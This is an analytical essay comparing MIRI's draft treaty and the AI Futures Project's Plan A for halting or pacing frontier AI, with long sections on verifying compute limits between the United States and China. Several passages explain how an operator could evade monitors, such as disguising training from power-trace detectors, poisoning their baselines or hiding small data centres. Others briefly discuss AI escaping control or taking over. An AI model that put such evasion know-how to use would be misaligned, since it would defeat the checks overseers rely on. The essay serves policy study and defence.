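The stages have no dates either. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START treaty on nuclear arms in 1991. If the first three stages took even a third of that time, the models in use when the halt began would be far more capable than those of 2025, and the draft's limits would need rewriting.

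### Costs and objections

Scher and colleagues admit that their plan has large drawbacks. It would mean giving up useful AI along with the dangerous kind, hurting the industry and its investors, and exposing secrets to foreign inspectors.

Under MIRI's draft, the United States would also give up its lead in AI, though not immediately. American companies would keep their existing models, and no Chinese company could lawfully train a rival above the cap. But the United States could no longer widen its lead, and if it had to sell China chips, it would gradually lose its advantage in computing power too. In the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, it gave up a potential lead in battleships but got a favourable ratio over Japan. MIRI's draft includes no such ratio, so the deal makes sense for the United States only if it considers superintelligence a greater threat than parity with China.

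Scher and colleagues concede that governments lacked the will to sign such an agreement in 2025. MIRI replied in its summary the following May that many policies lack political will until it suddenly appears, and that a crisis, a near miss or a popular movement could change the situation. That is a fair reason to have a text ready, but not to expect a crisis that would alarm both governments at once. The money involved makes an agreement harder to reach. Scher compares AI with CFCs, the chemicals that governments agreed to phase out to protect the ozone layer, and guesses that the AI industry is about thirty times as large as the CFC market was then.

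Critics ask why governments should stop now rather than wait until AI is closer to being dangerous. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and that controlling a dangerous model after training would take much more intrusive inspections. By then, chips would also have spread further, and states might have built secret data centres. This is one of their better arguments, but it also counts against their own draft, which treats existing models as safe.

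The ban on research provokes the strongest reactions, and Scher and colleagues say that they dislike it themselves. They argue that AI improves through both computing power and better methods, so limiting only one would let progress continue through the other. If training kept needing less computing power, home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. Inspectors might not be able to monitor them, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to try. The argument is sound for a halt that lasts decades, but governments might reasonably decide that the ban would do more harm than good if the halt lasted only two or three years.

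Much therefore depends on why the halt has to be so long. Scher and colleagues accept that five years might reduce the danger substantially, but they doubt that it would be enough, because nobody knows how hard the safety problem is. They would rather prepare for a long halt, which leaders could shorten if the work went well. (Under the consensus rule, both leaders would have to agree that it had.)

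Some researchers think a short pause would be enough because AI systems could soon do the safety research themselves. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems might not be able to solve the problem, while more capable ones might not be safe enough to trust with it. They concede that the idea could work if companies were far more careful than they are now. A council that refused to consider any use of AI in safety research could therefore prolong the halt unnecessarily.

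The plan would also give governments new powers that they could abuse. They would hold lists of AI researchers, monitor where they worked and gather the world's computing power into a limited number of known buildings. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the alternative is worse, because the people who controlled a superintelligence, perhaps fewer than ten, might gain power that nobody could take back. They point out that the United States already inspects nuclear plants and restricts nuclear research, and they suggest narrow legal powers and public reporting as safeguards.

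Their comparison is persuasive only to people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon. Those who doubt that would be weighing a definite increase in surveillance against a speculative danger. The safeguards would also depend on each country's courts and press, which could do much more to restrain the government in the United States than in China. The draft requires members to give asylum to people who report violations and to their families, but it has no comparable protection for a researcher whose own government misuses the list.

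## Proposals for verifying an AI agreement

MIRI's draft agreement depends on inspectors who can find AI chips, count them and determine what they are being used for. Any other agreement to cap computing power would too, since neither the United States nor China is likely to accept limits based only on the other's promise to do the same.

Researchers disagree about how soon states could verify an AI agreement. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart argue that states could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, if they had the political will to let foreign inspectors into their data centres. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. The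 estimates differ mostly because of how each group treats secrecy. Scher and Thiergart rely on physical access in place of technology that doesn't exist yet. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will run AI on the computers being inspected, and look for verification methods that would keep that work secret.

Suppose a company has 10,000 H100s in one data centre, which draws about 10 megawatts, and has ordered 1,000 more. Inspectors would have to account for the existing chips, the new ones, and any others the company may have elsewhere.

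### Counting the chips in the data centre

A company would first declare its chips to a register, giving their serial numbers and address. The declaration is weak evidence until someone compares it with sales records and visits the site. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Inspectors would also need to know which buildings the chips are in.

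Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If the company had secretly removed 100 of its 10,000 chips, inspectors who checked 300 serial numbers at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. They would have to check about 1,700 to have the same chance of detecting the removal of 16 chips, the number MIRI would leave unmonitored.

The closest precedent is START, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, and its successor New START, which took effect in 2011. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its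 warheads, which the hosts had covered to hide their design. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020, and they never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

Eighteen visits a year were enough partly because missiles are large and slow to build, and satellites could watch the silos between visits. The company's 10,000 chips could exceed MIRI's cap in one to three days, depending on the numerical precision they used, so occasional visits would prove very little about what the chips did between visits.

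START's permanent monitors were a better model for this. American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, and checked any vehicle leaving it that was big enough to carry a missile. Scher and Thiergart propose similar joint control of a data centre's exits, with cameras trained on the chips inside. They think most existing fences and cameras would be adequate if both sides could monitor them. The guards would have a harder job than at Votkinsk, though, because a chip is small enough to carry out in a rucksack.

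Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with substantial preparation, verifying rules on AI need be no harder than the nuclear verification that states have already managed. States would need affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets. They would also need a partial verification system already in place, with gaps they could close quickly once they wanted an agreement.

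An AI agreement would also need inspectors. According to AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Anyone good enough to inspect an AI company could probably get a much better-paid job there. AI inspectors might also have to revise their inspection rules every year or two, whereas the rules for chemical weapons have hardly changed since 1997.

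### Following the new shipment

New chips are easier to track than old ones, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced kind. Inspectors would record the chips at the factory and follow them through testing, packaging and delivery to the declared data centre. Each firm along the way would document what it received and passed on.

Inspectors could also check the factory's figures against its suppliers' records. An H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a thousand of them need 5,000 stacks, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the world's supply. If a factory bought enough memory for 1,200 chips but declared only 1,000, it would have to account for the memory for the other 200.

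Koopmanschap and Barten think this kind of tracking is already good enough, since governments could halt production at any plant that refused it. That is convincing for TSMC but less so for China's own factories. They don't address how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which in practice would require foreign inspectors to work inside SMIC. The inspectors would learn how many usable chips SMIC gets from each wafer, which American officials would like to know when deciding how tightly to restrict its machinery.

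After delivery, the chips could help show where they are. A server sends a chip a message and times the signed reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be less than 150 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer without extracting the secret key that signs the replies and moving it to another machine.

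A network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, according to an estimate that Ansari cites. Ansari considers the software version achievable in the near term, while Scher and Thiergart allow two to four years. Scher and Thiergart assume a stronger opponent, a state that owns the chips and can take them apart in a laboratory, and they doubt that the key in an H100 would remain secure against such an attack. Their assumption is the right one for an agreement between the United States and China.

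### Telling training from serving users

Once inspectors know that the company has 11,000 chips in the building, they have to find out what the chips are doing. Most would presumably be running finished models to answer users' requests. An agreement could permit this and still forbid large training runs.

One approach is to add up the chip-hours that a company can account for, though the precision inspectors need depends heavily on the cap. At 40% of peak speed, a run at MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, and the original 10,000 chips have nearly 88 million chip-hours in a year. The company would have to account for more than 99% of them to show that it had stayed below the cap. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, a year would be too short for a forbidden run at that site, even if the company accounted for none of the hours.

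Power use is the least intrusive evidence of what a chip is doing. Training repeats the same cycle of calculations thousands of times, which tends to give its power use a recognisable rhythm. In two studies from 2026, software that had learned from labelled examples recognised training with 97 or 98% accuracy, but detection fell as low as 43% when operators disguised the training in ways the software had not seen.

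*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reported a more promising method in November. The software learned to recognize only permitted work, rather than forbidden work, and raised an alarm at anything else. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single NVIDIA H200, a newer relative of the H100, and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The software caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

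This is a good result for one chip running a very small model. One false alarm is not enough to establish a rate, but if each of the company's chips produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than a thousand false alarms an hour. They would have to combine readings from many chips or tolerate a slower response.

An operator could also undermine the method while inspectors record the permitted work, which they have to do on the operator's own machines. In Kimpson's test, secretly adding 90 seconds of training to less than half an hour of these recordings could stop the monitor from detecting one kind of hidden training. The monitor still detected ordinary training, so a routine test would not have revealed the problem. Kimpson did not test an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to avoid detection, as a government presumably would.

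Training and serving are also becoming harder to tell apart. In much of today's post-training, a model writes many answers and learns from the best ones. Most of the computation goes into writing those answers, which is the same process as serving users.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical restriction that avoids much of this. The operator would divide its chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between them. Text for users would fit through the slow connections, but the constant exchange of updates in a large training run would not. Inspectors would only have to check the cables and network equipment, without seeing any code. However, the pods could not easily handle images or video, and Ansari reports that developers have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. A pod of 128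 H100s could also reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months, so the method is better suited to a higher cap.

### Repeating the work

The most precise check is to repeat some of the company's work and compare the results. A device on the network first makes a short fingerprint of all the data passing through it. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the data, but if anyone changes the data, the two will no longer match. Inspectors then pick some records at random. The company supplies the code and data behind them to a sealed computer, which confirms the fingerprints, runs the work again and reports only whether the work was what the company declared. Because the company can't predict which records the inspectors will pick, it has to keep all of them accurate.

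Both sides have to trust the sealed computer. Harack and colleagues would put it in a neutral data centre that the two governments build and guard together. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a MIRI design in which the confidential data never leaves the monitored facility, even encrypted. That should appeal more to an army or an AI company, but inspectors would have to trust a computer on their rival's premises. MIRI would address this by repeating the calculation on several different machines and wiping their memory afterwards.

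The fingerprinting device has to be trustworthy too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one that needs no processor trusted by both sides. It copies the traffic with passive optical splitters, which are simple enough to examine. It would also block attempts to smuggle information out through the timing of messages. A demonstration model would take a small team of engineers a few months to build.

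Chips could also record their own operations. NVIDIA's H100 already counts them, but the counters are meant to help programmers find faults, and Ansari considers them weak against anyone who wants to cheat. A secure meter would need a new design. Ansari cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it.

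Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think that on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Harack and colleagues prefer devices outside the chip, which developers might build and install after only several months of focused effort. They note that nobody can check the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so neither country could be sure that the other had not hidden something in the chip. This problem seems decisive against on-chip features for the next few years, and an agreement that had to wait for a new generation of chips could easily come too late.

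### Looking for hidden data centres

All these checks apply to chips that inspectors know about. Baker and colleagues observe that a sensible cheater targets the weakest part of a verification system, so the chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance of detecting it there. If the sensors in declared data centres became difficult to fool, a government that wanted to cheat would try to build an undeclared one.

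Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size can be recognised by its cooling towers, which are rare on such a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s could use the same sort of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every known data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones.

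Electricity records are also more useful for finding large data centres than small ones. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough for analysts to investigate individually. But 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other businesses use similar amounts of power.

These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that a government that tried might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult. Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic about satellites, which they think may be effective only if the agreement targets sites with more than 50,000 chips. They would rely on tracking the chips instead.

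The level of the cap again matters greatly, here because it determines how large a hidden site would need to be. A thousand hidden H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month but would need almost 80 years to reach 10²⁷, and even 10,000 would need eight years. A site capable of breaking a high cap would have to be large enough for satellites to have a fair chance of finding it, but one that looked like a supermarket could break MIRI's lower cap. MIRI's proposal would therefore need an almost complete count of existing chips at the start, because searching for buildings could not make up for a poor count.

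The people who buy the chips, install them and write the code for a secret project might reveal what satellites miss. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews nearly ready to use, since they need no new technology. They also include national intelligence agencies, which can intercept messages and break into computers as well. Nobody can say how well this would work. It depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and a small site needs few people. Harack and colleagues would use such evidence as a supplement but would not base an agreement on it.

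### How ready the methods are

| Method | What it can prove | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register and inspections | Declared chips are where the owner says | Number, type and address of chips | Under a year (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Tracking from the factory | New chips reach declared sites | Factory output and customers | 1–3 years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Location checks | A chip is within a certain distance | Its rough location | Near term in software (Ansari); 2–4 years (Scher and Thiergart) |
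| Power sensors | The work resembles what the owner declared | When and how hard the chips work | Tested on single chips (Kimpson) |
| Slow links between pods | No large run spans several pods | Network layout | Possible with existing equipment (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Repeating the work | The declared work took place | Code, data and weights, to a sealed computer | A few years (Harack and colleagues) |
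| Meters on chips | How much computing a chip did | Total use | About 6–8 years (Ansari) |
| Satellites | No large, unconcealed site is missing from the register | Little that a rival can't already see | Now, above 10 megawatts (Koopmanschap and Barten) |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | A suspicion is worth pursuing | Whatever the person knows | Nearly ready (Baker and colleagues) |

The methods that are ready mostly establish where chips are, while methods for establishing what the chips are doing need more work. Ansari finds the same mismatch across 20 hardware methods. If the two governments wanted an agreement next year, they could count chips, monitor facility entrances, limit network cabling and switch off anything they still could not check. This would be expensive but would not require new technology.

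A few groups began building and testing equipment in 2026. Amodo, an engineering firm, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a trial system for repeating work on a rack of H200s. Amodo also hosted the chip that Kimpson tested. Lucid Computing is installing monitoring equipment in a working cluster at a government-funded research institute. The institute's specialists will try to defeat the equipment without showing Lucid their plans beforehand, according to the company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. Lucid also offers researchers one cabinet in a data centre in Sunnyvale, California, for testing power, network and physical methods.

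The trials are tiny compared with the training run for GPT-6 Astra, which used 100,000 chips, and they have not yet had to satisfy two hostile governments. But letting specialists attack the equipment and publish what they find is the right way to start, because a Chinese official has little reason to believe an American company that vouches for its own sensor.

Researchers from the United States and China have begun writing about verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published in November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn broad aims into checkable claims and how both countries could trust the research behind the methods. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and need further testing.

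### Whether inspections would make a state easier to attack

Better technology may not be enough. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals rarely agree to keep fewer weapons, even though both should prefer such a deal because arming against each other often leaves them much poorer and no safer.

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control inspections must reveal enough for a rival to rule out cheating, but not so much that it learns where the inspected state's weapons are, how good they are and how to destroy them. A deal is possible only if some level of access meets both conditions, and often none does. They find this problem in the arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991, where the inspections that could have shown that Saddam Hussein had disarmed also gave the United States information about the forces that protected him.

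The nuclear test ban talks fit the argument well. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) reports that by early 1963 the two sides were only four inspections a year apart, a gap that looks easy to compromise on. But if Khrushchev's real worry was that inspectors would see how weak his country was, even the three inspections he had offered were a risk.

Harack and colleagues consider this trade-off between verification and secrecy the central political difficulty for some AI agreements. They argue that, in theory, a computer could remove it completely by proving that its work obeyed the rules while revealing nothing else. This is a good solution for models, code and data, even if real systems fall short of the ideal. The sealed computer would hide a model's details during inspection, as covers hid those of warheads under New START. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined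 have already shown on a small scale that organisations can inspect a piece of code together and then run it on data that each keeps private. An article in Lawfare points out that the parties can examine every byte of such code, whereas they cannot examine a human inspector so thoroughly.

A sealed computer does not conceal the location of the building it is in, however. A register of chips would show rivals which sites to attack, and MIRI's draft would let members bomb data centres in some circumstances. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and that deterrence and physical protection would reduce the danger. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because both superpowers also kept missile submarines at sea in secret positions, so neither could destroy all of the other's nuclear weapons by attacking the declared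 bases. Data centres can't be moved around in secret like submarines. A rival's satellites can probably find the largest ones already, so declaring them reveals little. Declaring small sites would reveal more, but these are also the sites that inspectors would be least likely to find by themselves.

Even with privacy technology, the register would tell each government how much computing power the other had. If China had fewer working chips than Americans believed, it might not want them to find out, for much the same reason as Khrushchev. The United States would probably mind less, since it has more chips and its companies advertise them.

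Engineers have suggested chips that slow down or stop unless an authority keeps renewing their licence. Such chips would be very effective for enforcement, but whoever controlled the licences could shut down a rival's AI in a crisis. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any shutdown or slowdown. Even with that safeguard, a government that feared war would be wise to refuse these chips and accept only hardware that measures computing use.

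The privacy methods address Coe and Vaynman's concern well for a company's trade secrets but rather poorly for a state's military secrets. An agreement covering only commercial data centres would be much easier to verify than one that also covered military computing, but leaving out the military would give each side an obvious place to cheat. Harack and colleagues suggest studying whether armed forces could use data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors would check before the owner moved them to a secret location. They also recommend that governments stop building AI data centres next to other sensitive military equipment. Governments could do this now, without a treaty, and inspectors could later visit the computers without seeing anything else.

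## The AI Futures Project's Plan A

MIRI's draft would stop AI near its 2025 level until researchers knew how to go further safely. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, would use similar inspections to let the United States and China keep improving AI, slowly and in step. The project is an American nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, a forecast of how a race to superintelligence might go wrong. *AI 2040* is a story that runs from 2027 to 2040, but the deal at its centre, Plan A, is a recommendation. As Hamamoto (2026) explains in *What Is AI 2040?*, the six authors think most AI policy proposals stop looking workable once someone tries to write a plausible story in which they succeed, so they tested Plan A by writing one.

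Plan A's main goal is to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and build better systems faster and faster. In its scenario without a deal, AI automates the programming behind AI research early in 2030 and reaches superintelligence about a year later. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Thomas Larsen, who led the work, wants to spread that progress over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

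### The terms of the deal

In Plan A, an American president proposes the deal in 2029, and China accepts. For the first year both countries halt new training runs but let existing models keep serving users. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first. By the end of the year the two governments have accounted for the chips of every company with more than about 2,800 H100-equivalents. About 1% of the world's AI computing power can't be traced through sales records, mostly because of smuggling. Analysts find half of that in satellite images, and the governments offer money and an amnesty for the rest.

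Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, reports a slightly lower estimate in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which is that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Epoch AI, which has no power to demand records, has traced about 78% of frontier chips to their owners. Governments could certainly do better than that with chips sold openly, but smuggled chips would be much harder to find.

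The two countries would control new chips jointly. Each would send inspectors to the few firms that design and make them, and those firms could sell only to licensed customers. All chips, old and new, would go to licensed data centres, where auditors from the other country could check how they were used. Alexander expects the monitoring equipment to take one or two years to develop, which is optimistic compared with the five years of serious effort that Harack and colleagues thought states would need.

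Under Plan A, research restarts publicly in 2030. Companies publish their training methods, code and logs of what their research data centres are doing, but keep model weights secret and customers' conversations private. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, argues that this would expose dangerous work faster than monthly visits from government auditors, because rival companies and scientists everywhere would be watching. Publication would also let other companies and countries catch up with the frontier, which the project wants because it fears a world in which one company or president controls all the best AI.

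Plan A caps AI capabilities. Both governments raise the cap at the same time and at the same rate until 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field. They then hold it there for five years while vast numbers of these systems study how to make superintelligence safe, working in guarded data centres and monitoring one another. In 2040 regulators cautiously let progress resume.

The restart date is the least fixed of these terms. Alexander says the quick move to superintelligence in 2040 is there for the narrative, and Kokotajlo would let the pause continue indefinitely if the safety problem remained unsolved. The restrictions would relax once regulators are confident in the science, but like MIRI's condition, this one has no measurable test.

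Below the ceiling, the member countries favour larger training runs over better algorithms, because they can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm. Plentiful chips would also let developers choose safer but less efficient designs. For example, developers could stay with models that reason in words, even if those needed ten times as many chips as future models that might reason in strings of numbers people can't read. In the story, the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, 300 times as many as at the start of 2029.

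### What a hidden project could do

In one branch of Plan A's story, China hides 500,000 H100-equivalents before signing the agreement. Plan A projects that the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, with half of them used for AI research and development. The secret project would then have 0.25% of the world's AI computing power, or 0.5% as much as open research uses.

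This would still be a very large cluster by 2026 standards. At 40% of peak speed, it could do 10²⁷ FLOP, slightly more than OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra, in about two months. It would need about 500 megawatts of power, and Plan A places it under a hydroelectric station. Koopmanschap and Barten thought a determined government might, with difficulty, hide up to 100,000 H100-equivalents, so a site five times that size would be at high risk of discovery.

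The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence, because AI research depends heavily on computing power. A reply to critics under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* puts the secret project's compute at about a thirtieth of what leading labs had before the deal. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the AI Futures Project also estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If that rule works in reverse, the secret project would need about 11 years to make the progress a leading lab would make in one.

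This result depends heavily on the number of hidden chips. Comments under *Additional Research for Plan A* quote the AI Futures Project's estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times the number in the story, before allowing for later detection. If the thirtyfold gap refers to a hidden project of the size in the story, one of median size would need only about five years.

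Kokotajlo responds more generally to worries about hidden projects by arguing that if a government could reach superintelligence in two years on so few chips, labs working openly with hundreds of times as many could do it in a few months, so the race is even more dangerous than the deal. This is a good reason to prefer some agreement to none, but it does not lengthen the time the agreement has.

Open research would shorten that time. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* estimates that two-thirds of progress in algorithms and data would leak to a covert project, along with a tenth of the progress from larger training runs. Weighting the two equally, the project could use 38% of all progress. If only a group of isolated auditors saw the research and passed on what mattered for safety, the figure would be 24%. Near-total secrecy would reduce it to 7%, but outsiders would then learn almost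 nothing about whether the AI was safe.

A single discovery could shorten it much more. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that researchers might publish a learning algorithm efficient enough to make modest hardware dangerous, and called for legal limits on sharing AI research. MIRI's draft contains such limits. Kokotajlo replied that such limits would restrict speech and make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to them if they had enough political support. Plan A lets regulators forbid companies to use a dangerous method, but the method would already be public, and a hidden project would have no reason to obey the ban.

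Better chips would have a similar effect, since universities might eventually own enough computing power to train a dangerous model. *Additional Research for Plan A* also considers hidden projects much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has automated AI research. In the story, the deal begins a year before that point. In July 2026, however, Kokotajlo gave even odds of full automation by the end of 2028. If that happens, a deal signed in 2029 would be too late.

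### Destroying each other's new compute

Plan A allows so many new chips that, if the deal collapsed, both countries could race with far more computing power than they had when they signed. It therefore gives each country the means to destroy what the other has built since signing. Kokotajlo calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

Under Plan A, new American chips would stop working unless they regularly received a code from China, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. The United States would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada, where neither country could defend them. If Chinese troops entered Mongolia to seize the American chips, the Americans would destroy the chips before leaving. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* argues that data centres further from the rival would be more likely to cause a war,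 or to survive because attacking them was too much trouble.

Each side would keep a reserve proportional to what it had before the deal, which the other side could not touch. The aim is to return both sides to where they started.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a rougher kind of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If any state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They argued that sabotage is easy enough that the leading powers already face this threat.

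Their proposal needs no treaty, inspectors or agreed ceiling, so governments that can't agree on anything could still use it. But each government has to rely on its own spying to judge whether a rival's project has become a bid for dominance, and a physical attack would probably hit the rival's home territory. Plan A lets both sides see the research and moves the targets abroad, but it requires both sides to make themselves vulnerable on purpose.

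Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks this vulnerability could itself cause a crisis. Countries deter nuclear attack with weapons that would survive one, whereas undefended data centres might tempt a government to seize or destroy them during a false alarm. The temptation may be smaller than he suggests, because a country that attacked first would still expect to lose its own new chips, but it would be larger for a country harmed less by that loss. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a scenario in which China triggers the destruction because the American economy has come to depend more on AI.

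Friedman also complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient pieces of land. Kokotajlo answers that other countries could take their place, and that some would be keen to, since hosting the chips would bring money and some power over how AI develops to a country with no AI industry.

### Why China and the United States might sign

In the scenario, China accepts the agreement mainly because it is losing the AI race. The United States has more computing power, which would keep it ahead, and a country that gets superintelligence even six months late might be at the winner's mercy. China prefers an enforced tie to that risk. Its leaders also worry about unemployment, unrest and AI that nobody controls.

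Kokotajlo doubts that Chinese leaders see things this way yet. He thinks they don't take the risk of losing control of AI seriously and expect their position to improve with time. As long as they hold both views, he thinks, they would probably refuse a deal. *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that they are unlikely to change their minds. It describes China as a confident rising power that leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else, and says that deciding within a few years that it needs one of the most invasive agreements in history would be a sharp change. Kokotajlo accepts that his argument weakens if China catches up, but adds that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal.

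That reply is fair, but it shows how limited the opportunity for a deal is. Whichever country is behind has a reason to sign that the other lacks, so the prospect of a tie isn't enough to get both to sign. The leading country needs some other reason, and Kokotajlo himself guesses that the United States is the less likely of the two to want a deal.

Kokotajlo offers Americans three reasons for the deal. Their own AI might escape their control. A president or chief executive who commanded superintelligence could become a dictator. Other nuclear powers might go to war if they saw that the United States was about to dominate them. He thinks any one reason should be enough, even for an official who cares only about the national interest. The second reason is the most original, and it should appeal to Congress, the armed forces and voters. It is less likely to persuade the president, who would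 have to propose the deal and might expect to be in command, and Kokotajlo admits that this is the hardest case.

### What Washington would give up

Many American officials would look first at how much China would gain. According to Forethought, in the plan's figures the United States has 80% of the world's AI computing power before the deal and China has 8%. By 2040 the United States has 35%, China 20%, and the rest of the world 45%. America's computing advantage over China would fall from ten to one to less than two to one, and its lead in algorithms would disappear because everyone would publish them.

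Plan A would require the United States to give up an advantage it already has, whereas the Washington Naval Treaty mainly required it to give up ships it might never have built. Forethought fears that if the deal then collapsed and nobody destroyed any chips, China's industrial strength could let it win the race that followed, which would probably lead to a single global dictator. Even so, Forethought thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

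The untouchable reserves partly address the objection. Since they are divided according to the old shares of compute, destroying everything else would restore America's ten-to-one advantage in compute, but not its lead in algorithms, because China would still know what American companies had published. The reserves also make the threat unequal, since China would have to give up its near-parity to punish an American breach.

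The AI Futures Project has moved towards a plan that requires less of the US government at the start. In August 2026 it suggested that the United States might regulate its own companies first and then try to extend the rules to China. Its options include a temporary pause in improving frontier models, and a rule that companies devote perhaps 70% of their computing power to outside customers and 25% to open safety work. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September that the leading labs use about half of their compute for AI research and development, and that cutting this to around 10% would slow the race significantly. He expects such limits to slow China too, because so much Chinese progress comes from copying. Congress could adopt them without trusting China or admitting Chinese inspectors, so they seem far more feasible than data centres in Mongolia.

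### Who decides what is allowed

Plan A has detailed rules for finding chips and for destroying them, but hardly any for settling disagreements in between. In its scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. Such AI would be very valuable, but it could pick up new abilities after its safety tests. Chinese regulators consider it acceptable, while American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

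*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that agreements are meant to replace this sort of contest with something more predictable, as the World Trade Organization's rules on disputes are supposed to do. A government would hesitate to give its rival the power to cripple its economy without knowing how the two would settle a dispute before it came to that. The paper asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The lack of a way to settle disputes may also be hard to fix, because two members can deadlock and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

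Kokotajlo replies that the authors debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He thinks openness and the threat of destruction would be a large improvement on the present even if governments had to improvise in each case. He also sees some merit in the fact that a government carrying out the threat would have to destroy its own new chips. No government would do that over a tariff, he argues, so it would use the threat only against something that really frightened it and handle other disputes through ordinary diplomacy.

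That account is reasonable for extreme cases. In the more common cases, where the danger is disputed, Plan A favours the country that wants to go ahead, because the objecting government must make a threat to stop it. MIRI's council has the opposite bias, because its limits stay in place until both countries agree to loosen them. Plan A could adopt that rule for new training methods without changing much else. This would make deadlock safer, but it would also let either country hold up the other's industry for reasons unrelated to safety.

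### The "dry tinder" objection

Forethought's main criticism is that the longer the plan lasts, the more dangerous its collapse would be, because chips keep accumulating. Computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, one that would have taken a year with 2030's compute would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. A government that broke the deal could also start using every algorithm that companies had published but regulators had banned.

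The response window, the time in which the other side could detect the breach and act, would also shrink. Inspectors would have to notice the breach within days or even hours, while expert-level AI systems helped the cheating state deceive them. The other side would then have to destroy the chips before the cheating state could copy its new model elsewhere. Enforcement would be even harder with more than two powers. If only China could reach some of Europe's data centres, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them.

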